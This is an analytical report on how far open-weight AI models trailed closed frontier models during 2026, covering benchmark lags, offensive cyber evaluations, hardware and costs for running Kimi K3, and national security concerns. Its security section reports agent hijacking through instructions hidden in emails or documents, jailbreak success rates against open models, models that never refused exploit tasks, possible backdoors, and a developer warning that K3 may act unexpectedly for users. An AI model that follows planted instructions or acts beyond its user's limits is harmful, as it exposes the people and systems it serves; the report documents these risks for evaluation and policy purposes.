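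In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models also double their time horizon every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month and catch up in about eleven months. This projection is fragile. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and scaling01 puts the frontier's doubling time at about four months, in which case open-weight models would hardly gain on closed ones.

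### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also found a six-month lag on a separate set of agent benchmarks, where GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5.2. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb had found a lag of only 3.4 months.

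The difference again seems to come from unseen tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a favourable set-up on the mathematics tests by using Z.ai's own prompt, without which its scores were 5–10% lower.

CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, so its estimate of the lag fell by two months between the two models. Some of that drop may come from differences in the tests, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

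Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Its scores alarmed American commentators. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but that lead might have disappeared. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

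Estimates of K3's lag varied widely. scaling01 compared K3 with the closed models just above and below it on the Artificial Analysis index and got 1.2 to 1.6 months. A preliminary ECI score of 155.5, based on the first available results, gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Raschka's figure was 95 days, counted to the day K3's weights came out, which implies that K3 matched GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI on 23 April.

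K3 also seemed weaker in use than its scores implied. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thought it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests, but he found it brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues scored K3 above Fable 5 on their own composite but still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's software around it. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, which means Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons. K3 was still an advance for anyone relying on downloadable models. On 1 September the ECI score gap was 5 points, down from an average of 8 in the first five months of the year.

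### From August to December 2026

Among closed developers, OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Chinese companies released mostly smaller, cheaper models in the same weeks, according to 佘's (2026) commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"). The score gap on the Intelligence Index reached 12 points.

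Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale through Moonshot's own service on 23 October and scored 55 on that index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models shrank from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

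Raschka's figure of 93 days for 3 December comes from the Progress Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The EconoTimes headline presents 93 days as the time K3.1 Pro took to catch up, but 29 of those days came after Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service 12 days before publishing them.

Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model. It scored 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best Chinese and American open-weight models were therefore about three months apart, and a country that could not or would not use Chinese models would have been nearly six months behind the frontier.

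If no other open-weight model beat K3 on the Progress Index before K3.1 Pro, the lag grew from 95 days on 27 July to 194 by 3 November, then fell to 64 the next day. It averaged about 129 days, or a little over four months, from 27 July to 3 December. That is the most recent estimate the published data allow, and it is close to Epoch AI's average for the start of the year, though the two estimates use different indexes and different rules for measuring the lag.

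### Is the lag shrinking?

The table lists the main estimates, roughly in order of the period they cover. "At release" means on the day the weights came out, unless the row gives another date.

| Source | Period | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, on Epoch AI's 2024 report | March 2023 to July 2024 | Time until an open-weight model matched GPT-4 | About 16 months |
| Raschka | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B at release, Progress Index | 71 days |
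| Raschka | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release, Progress Index | 130 days |
| Cloutier and colleagues | September 2024 to May 2025 | Time to close the initial gap to o1-preview, reasoning benchmarks | 8.5 months |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | September 2024 to August 2025 | Time to match o1 on WeirdML | More than 11 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, average over capability levels | 3.5 months |
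| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, average over days | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | November 2025 to April 2026 | Time to match Claude Opus 4.5, agent benchmarks | 4.8 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nearest closed model | About 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, nearest closed model | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 at its announcement | 1.2–1.6 months (Artificial Analysis), 4.4–5.3 months (ECI) |
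| Raschka | July 2026 | Kimi K3 at release, Progress Index | 95 days |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Fit to METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, Progress Index | 177 days |

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking fast. They divide the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. By their count the lag halves with every era, and it was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the agent era. But this trend rests on only three data points, and the last depends on which closed model they measure from. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable in practice, although GPT-5.2 did better on the paper's benchmarks. Measuring from GPT-5.2 gives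 a lag of six months, which is less than a third shorter than in the reasoning era. And if the benchmarks miss the reliability for which they chose Opus 4.5, an open-weight model that matches its benchmark score may not be as reliable.

Dborin (2026), one of Doubleword's founders, forecast in *Prediction* that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he did not believe the forecast himself. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate Artificial Analysis measures, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding measure but grew moderately on most of the others.

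Much of the dispute over the lag comes from differences in which tasks each index measures. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index that scaling01 examined, so it mostly tracks the kind of work on which open-weight models have caught up fastest. In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to Chinese and American models on that index and on the broader ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese line was about six months behind and never catches up.

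Dborin's straight line was closest to being right in late October, when K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and its weights were days from release. By 3 December, the open-weight leader was two to three months behind on that index too, because Opus 5.5, the only closed model ahead of K3.1 Pro in October, had come out in September. Dborin's flat average has held up much better than his line, although nobody has rerun his 18 measures since June.

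On this evidence, the lag fell between the GPT-4 period and 2025 and has been roughly steady since. In the GPT-4 period, open-weight models took well over a year to match closed ones. Part of the fall was luck, because the closed frontier paused long enough for open-weight models to catch up. The broad averages since then have stayed around four or five months, though the two lowest, both from Epoch AI, count near-ties as ties. The evidence that the lag is still shrinking is good for coding but weak for general capability. The best sign of a wider improvement is the drop in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six, but it rests on two models and a changed set of tests. The evidence that the lag is growing is weaker still, because WeirdML's results stop in 2025 and the rise in Epoch AI's estimate from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to mean much.

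Even if the lag in months holds steady, users of open-weight models can fall more releases behind when frontier models come out more often. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with an average of 120 days between frontier releases in the reasoning era. At those rates, the 8.5-month open-weight lag in the reasoning era covered about two new frontier models, and the 4.8-month lag in the agent era covered about three.

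## Is the lag longer for cyber capabilities?

Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about as much on short hacking exercises as they do in general, and by more on attacks that take many steps. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack.

The general lag figures average over many kinds of work, from exam questions to software repairs. A country outside a single AGI project could tolerate a longer lag in most of them, but it would have less room for error in abilities that a hostile state could use against its power grid, banks or ministries. Cyber is the best area for checking whether the lag differs from the average, because government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan all tested the cyber capabilities of open-weight models in 2026.

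An attacker has to find a flaw in a program (a vulnerability), then write code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't (an exploit). Breaking into an organisation usually takes a long series of such steps, since the attacker has to move from one machine to the next. Defenders need much the same skills to find and fix the flaws first.

### Short tasks and simulated attacks

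The most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was made by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A person with a technical background but little cyber experience could typically solve the 18 easiest tasks. The next 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, the next 19 someone with three to ten years, and the last 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) per attempt.

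GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models against simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was at least seven months.

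Small differences in reliability could explain why the lag is longer on long attacks. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. The chance of completing 32 steps in a row is then 0.98^32, or about 52%, for the first and 0.95^32, or about 19%, for the second. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can retry failed steps. AISI notes that it can't tell from its results why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan.

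AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed attack is weak evidence of how a model would perform against well-defended targets.

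The cyber lag seems to have shrunk since 2025. AISI's internal tests put open-weight models from January to September of that year 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. In 2026, AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. This makes the drop more believable, but the evidence for it comes from only two open-weight models.

Lyptus Research, which also measures offensive cyber ability, got a similar result in spring 2026 by estimating time horizons from 291 tasks. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The best models' time horizons had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so a closed model could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as an open one.

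Spending on tokens can matter more than the lag. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on the tasks that both models solved every time. A country could therefore give an open-weight model more attempts for the same money and make up part of the lag. This would probably help less on long attacks, since GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

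### The jump in April 2026

CAISI found GLM-5.2 as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, so GLM-5.2's cyber lag was shorter than its six-month general lag. CAISI's cyber benchmarks use self-contained challenges, which would explain why its result matches AISI's for short tasks.

But Opus 4.6 came out before a sudden advance at the closed frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI said the two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, and warned that its lag figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on its Cyber ECI (Epoch Capabilities Index), which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

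A jump like this widens the score gap immediately, but the lag grows only later, if open-weight developers take longer than usual to catch up. If they had continued to trail the old closed-model trend by four to seven months, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after it appeared.

The score gap was clear on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. A model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. CAISI measured scores of 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

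In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes scored Kimi K3, the next open-weight model tested, at 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24%. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in only one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven runs out of ten.

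The evaluation was preliminary, and because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a few of their tests. ExploitBench alone determined K3's overall cyber score. Even so, K3 looks weaker at cyber than in general ability. It was roughly level with GPT-5.5 in general ability by Raschka's measure, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with the 41% CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5. CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 differ by about three points, so a change in set-up probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

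### How GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held its weights back for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter underlying model that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. All the improvement came from further training.

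That was enough to raise the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to KrASIA. These are Z.ai's own figures, but there is good reason to take them seriously. The lower figure agrees with the British and American result for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("China's open AI GLM-5.3 has over twice its predecessor's attack-code ability, finds IPA's AI safety body"). The higher figure is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so on this benchmark an open-weight model had nearly matched the April jump in about four months.

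Z.ai could have raised a public benchmark score by training towards it, but GLM-5.3 also did well on practical work. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

GLM-5.3 was still weaker at the later stages of an attack. Z.ai's figures put it level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at developing exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at the early stages than at complete operations. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks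 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting a freely available rival as dangerous. However, the paper cites a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

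GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but does not match it. It scored 160 on the Cyber ECI, while Mythos Preview scored 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of GPT-5.4, from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry concluded in mid-October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

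Lee and Barry counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been due at the end of August. Measured to that date, its lag under the first-date rule was between four and five months, because the first closed models to score at least 160 came out in April. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, scored 171, so the closed leaders had gained 14 points in about six months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

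### Comparing the cyber lag with the general lag

The table lists the cyber estimates. All are for the best open-weight models of their time, except that V4 Pro was weaker than some rivals at cyber.

| Open-weight model | Source | Test | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | Internal evaluations | 6–10 months |
| Open models in spring 2026 | The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Time horizons | 5.7 months |
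| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber score | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber ECI, mid-October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag for cyber capabilities may be only slightly longer than the lag for general capability. Epoch AI puts the cyber lag at six to seven months and the general lag at four months, or six by a stricter rule, but both general figures date from the first half of the year. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model on the Progress Index in mid-October, the general lag by Raschka's method was then about 176 days, or nearly six months, and the cyber lag was longer by about a month at most.

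The two lags may have diverged since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the general lag to 64 days in early November, but it shortened the cyber lag only if it also beat GLM-5.3's cyber score. If no open-weight model had done so by early December, the cyber lag had grown to more than seven months. A country might then need one model for general work and another for cyber defence.

These comparisons also measure what closed models can do, which is often more than their customers can use. UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' maximum ability by switching off system-level safeguards that stay on in the public versions. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. For a country choosing between an open-weight model and ordinary paid access, the usable cyber gap could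 therefore be smaller than the table shows.

### Biology and military uses

Cyber results are a poor guide to other abilities that affect a country's security, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about those abilities from its tests. The lag can also vary by skill outside security, as the seven-month lag on Epoch AI's furniture test shows.

In biology, CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did. This result can't be used to estimate a lag, because a weak model may answer every question and get many wrong.

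CAISI's science benchmarks include some biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond and 75% on FrontierScience, compared with 93% and 83% for Mythos Preview. Both benchmarks mix biology with physics and chemistry, and their questions have short or multiple-choice answers. They test knowledge and reasoning, but laboratory work also requires practical skill and judgement over weeks. If biology follows the same pattern as cyber, the lag on long laboratory projects would be longer than these scores suggest.

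The lag is even harder to capture in one number for military uses, because hacking, planning operations and analysing satellite images require different skills, and the lag could differ for each. A defence ministry would have to test open-weight models on its own tasks, including long ones, before relying on any of these averages.

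## What does a country need in order to run and adapt a downloaded model?

Analysts measure the lag up to the day a developer publishes a model's weights. To use the weights, a country also needs chips, electricity, engineers, software that lets the model carry out tasks, and people to test the results. If a ministry takes six months after the release to arrange all this, the country's actual lag is six months longer than the published one.

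A well-equipped government can be much quicker. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, installed it on cloud servers under its own control, and finished its assessment on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. Few governments have CAISI's staff or its access to chips.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the accelerators' own fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits (one byte) each or 1.4 TB at 4 bits. With 192 GB of memory per accelerator, as in Nvidia's B200, holding the weights alone would take 15 accelerators at 8 bits (2,800 / 192 = 14.6) or 8 at 4 bits (1,400 / 192 = 7.3).

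Moonshot trained the model to work at 4-bit precision and published the weights that way, so a country that runs the 4-bit version loses little or no quality. But the file is 1.56 TB because Moonshot kept some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* (2026). Eight B200s hold only 1.536 TB, so the weights need nine.

Nine is also too few in practice, because the chips need spare memory for each user's session and engineers usually split a model across whole servers of eight chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives a minimum of 16 B200s. The model barely fits on one server of eight newer B300s, which have 288 GB each. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of installation recipes, uses 32 of the older H200s.

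Memory is the bottleneck because K3 uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Most of the weights belong to 896 "experts", and only 16 of these process each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at once. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, and serving even one user takes about 16 chips. SemiAnalysis gives a retail rent of $2.60 per hour for a similar chip. At that price, 16 chips cost about $364,000 a year, which almost any government could afford.

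### Serving a ministry or a whole economy

How many users those chips can serve depends heavily on the software and the kind of work. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, and each user got about nine tokens a second. Each chip processed 93 tokens a second, counting both input and output. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* (2026) reports 3,976 on the same type of chip, about 43 times as many.

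Much of the difference probably comes from caching. SemiAnalysis imitated coding agents, which send the model the same long history at every step, so the software can store its earlier work and skip most of the processing. Lambda used random text, which left nothing to reuse. Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input to its own service is already cached when customers use K3 for coding.

The estimate below is for a ministry with 10,000 staff and an economy with 20 million workers. It assumes that each person uses a million tokens per eight-hour working day, counting text that the model reads again at every step. This is modest, since one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks could use 100 million. The country installs enough chips for twice its average demand, to cover busy periods. Each chip processes 4,579 tokens a second, the speed that SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* (2026)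 reports for a well-tuned system, and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| | Ministry | National economy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per working day | 10 billion | 20 trillion |
| Chips needed | About 150 | About 300,000 |
| Rent per year at $2.60 an hour | $3.5 million | $7 billion |
| Electricity supply | 0.3 megawatts | 0.6 gigawatts |
| Chips needed at Lambda's speed | About 7,500 | About 15 million |

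The ministry's needs would fit into two or three racks. The economy would need the output of a medium-sized power station and more chips than most countries could buy. If workers used ten million tokens a day, the economy would need three million chips. Rents could also rise, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla reported in Epoch AI's newsletter in June 2026.

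A country short of chips could use smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI had published no newer estimate by late November 2026, but Mozilla found that September that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best on a single chip 23 points below. A small model can still be enough for a narrow job. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who use one on their phones, without a signal, to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

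### Running costs

Official tests suggest that open-weight models are usually cheaper to use than closed ones of similar ability. AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. The same run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek has since raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla.

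The cost advantage is smaller against cheap closed models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

A country that runs its own copy pays for the chips even when they are idle. The ministry in the table would use 2.5 trillion tokens over 250 working days, so its rent of $3.5 million comes to about $1.40 per million tokens. On Moonshot's own service, a million tokens would cost about $0.70 if 90% were stored input, 9% new input and 1% output. The ministry would therefore pay roughly twice as much to run its own copy, unless it found other work for the chips at night.

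### Engineers, agent software and testing

Lambda's 16-chip installation needs two servers joined by a fast network, 1.9 TB of shared storage and a pre-release version of vLLM. Without certain settings, the chips freeze the first time the two servers exchange data. vLLM's developers had already done much of the hard work by redesigning part of the program to handle K3, and they released the result on the day the weights came out. A country would depend on this free software as well as the weights, but it could keep a copy of both.

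In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge with open models, 23% the complexity of installing and scaling them, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Projects using open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. The respondents were mostly ordinary software developers, and a government with its own engineers might do better.

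A model only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and sends back the results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness fails to return all the model's earlier reasoning. The choice among compatible harnesses seems to matter little, as K3 scored 67.5 on the DeepSWE coding benchmark with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another. Moonshot also warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, so a ministry would need to set explicit limits on what the model may do.

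To check for installation mistakes, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores for GLM-5.2, as it had for V4 Pro. A country would also need to test the model on its own languages and documents, because a good average score can hide a serious weakness. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tax office with long case files would need to know that before choosing V4 Pro.

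### The security of foreign weights

A ministry that runs a model locally keeps control of its data. But the developer cannot monitor the model for misuse, so the country has to deal with any weaknesses itself.

The most serious weakness for a government is probably agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or document that an agent will read. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party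 narratives as the American models did.

The American commerce secretary used these results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the announcement had a political purpose. But in CAISI's later and more favourable report on GLM-5.2, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore varies a lot between models, and a country can reduce it by choosing its model carefully and limiting which files and accounts an agent can reach.

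Weak refusals matter less when a ministry uses a model for its own work. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That may even suit a team that tests its own government's defences. But criminals can download the same model, and users can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

A foreign developer could also have trained a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into the weights. Just Security published an argument that backdoors, hijacking and political bias are all measurable, and that governments should therefore test models against a common standard. This is convincing for hijacking and bias, but a backdoor is harder to rule out because it may appear only in response to a trigger that the testers don't know.

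### What the download leaves out

Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report and three of its infrastructure tools, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A country would need more than this to make a similar model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe, a full account of what the developer trained the model on and how it prepared the data.

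A downloaded model also stays as it was at release, so its knowledge becomes dated. The country gets an improved version only if the developer publishes one, though upgrading can then be easy. According to the cloud company Spheron, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.56 TB, the same as K3's, and run on the same server of eight B300s.

A country can improve its copy by fine-tuning it. Adjusting every weight in K3 would take far more memory than running it. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 5.6 TB, and common training methods also store a correction and two running averages for each weight. The total is about 22 TB, which requires at least 117 chips with 192 GB each. Another method trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model. This would probably be enough to teach K3 a ministry's terminology or improve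 its grasp of a minority language.

Experts can achieve a lot by fine-tuning, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.3 from the same underlying model as GLM-5.2. But Z.ai already had the data, the training software and the staff who had built the original. An excluded country would have to develop these before it could make a successor to K3, and it would also need the computing power for a new training run. Some countries have started to build this capacity. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Switzerland gained experience from this that it could not get by downloading K3, even if K3 is more capable.

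### Which countries have enough chips?

Most countries have very little computing power for AI. Researchers at Oxford University found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, while more than 150 had virtually no access to the computing power for training modern models, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The United States had 26 such centres, China 22, Germany 7 and Singapore 6, according to iAfrica. These counts suggest that very few countries could run K3 for a whole economy. They don't show how many could run it for a ministry, which a government could do with a few racks in an ordinary data centre.

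A data centre on a country's own soil may still be subject to a foreign government's orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of total investment and 56% of investment in projects with reported AI uses. Domestic companies operated only 11% by value. These figures are rough, because the operators of projects worth 36% of the total could not be identified and data collection stopped in 2024. Even so, a single project led by the United States could order American operators to stop serving an excluded country, which would then lose much of its computing power even though the chips were still there.

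Export controls would limit what the country could buy instead. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and to several groups of countries that already faced restrictions (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In those five countries, the rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which pushes these countries towards the foreign operators that Richardson and colleagues warn about.

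The controls can also restrict renting chips abroad. Under the same rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 300 B200s, which would be enough for the ministry in the table but is about a thousandth of what the economy would need.

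The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Most countries can therefore still buy American chips, and they would be wise to do so before a single project exists. Export controls would not disable chips a country already owned, so it could keep running its downloaded models. But the chips would wear out, and newer models might be too large for them. K3 already takes 32 of the older H200s but only 8 B300s. Moonshot also tested K3 on chips from other vendors, so a country cut off by the United States might manage with Chinese chips, if China had enough to sell.

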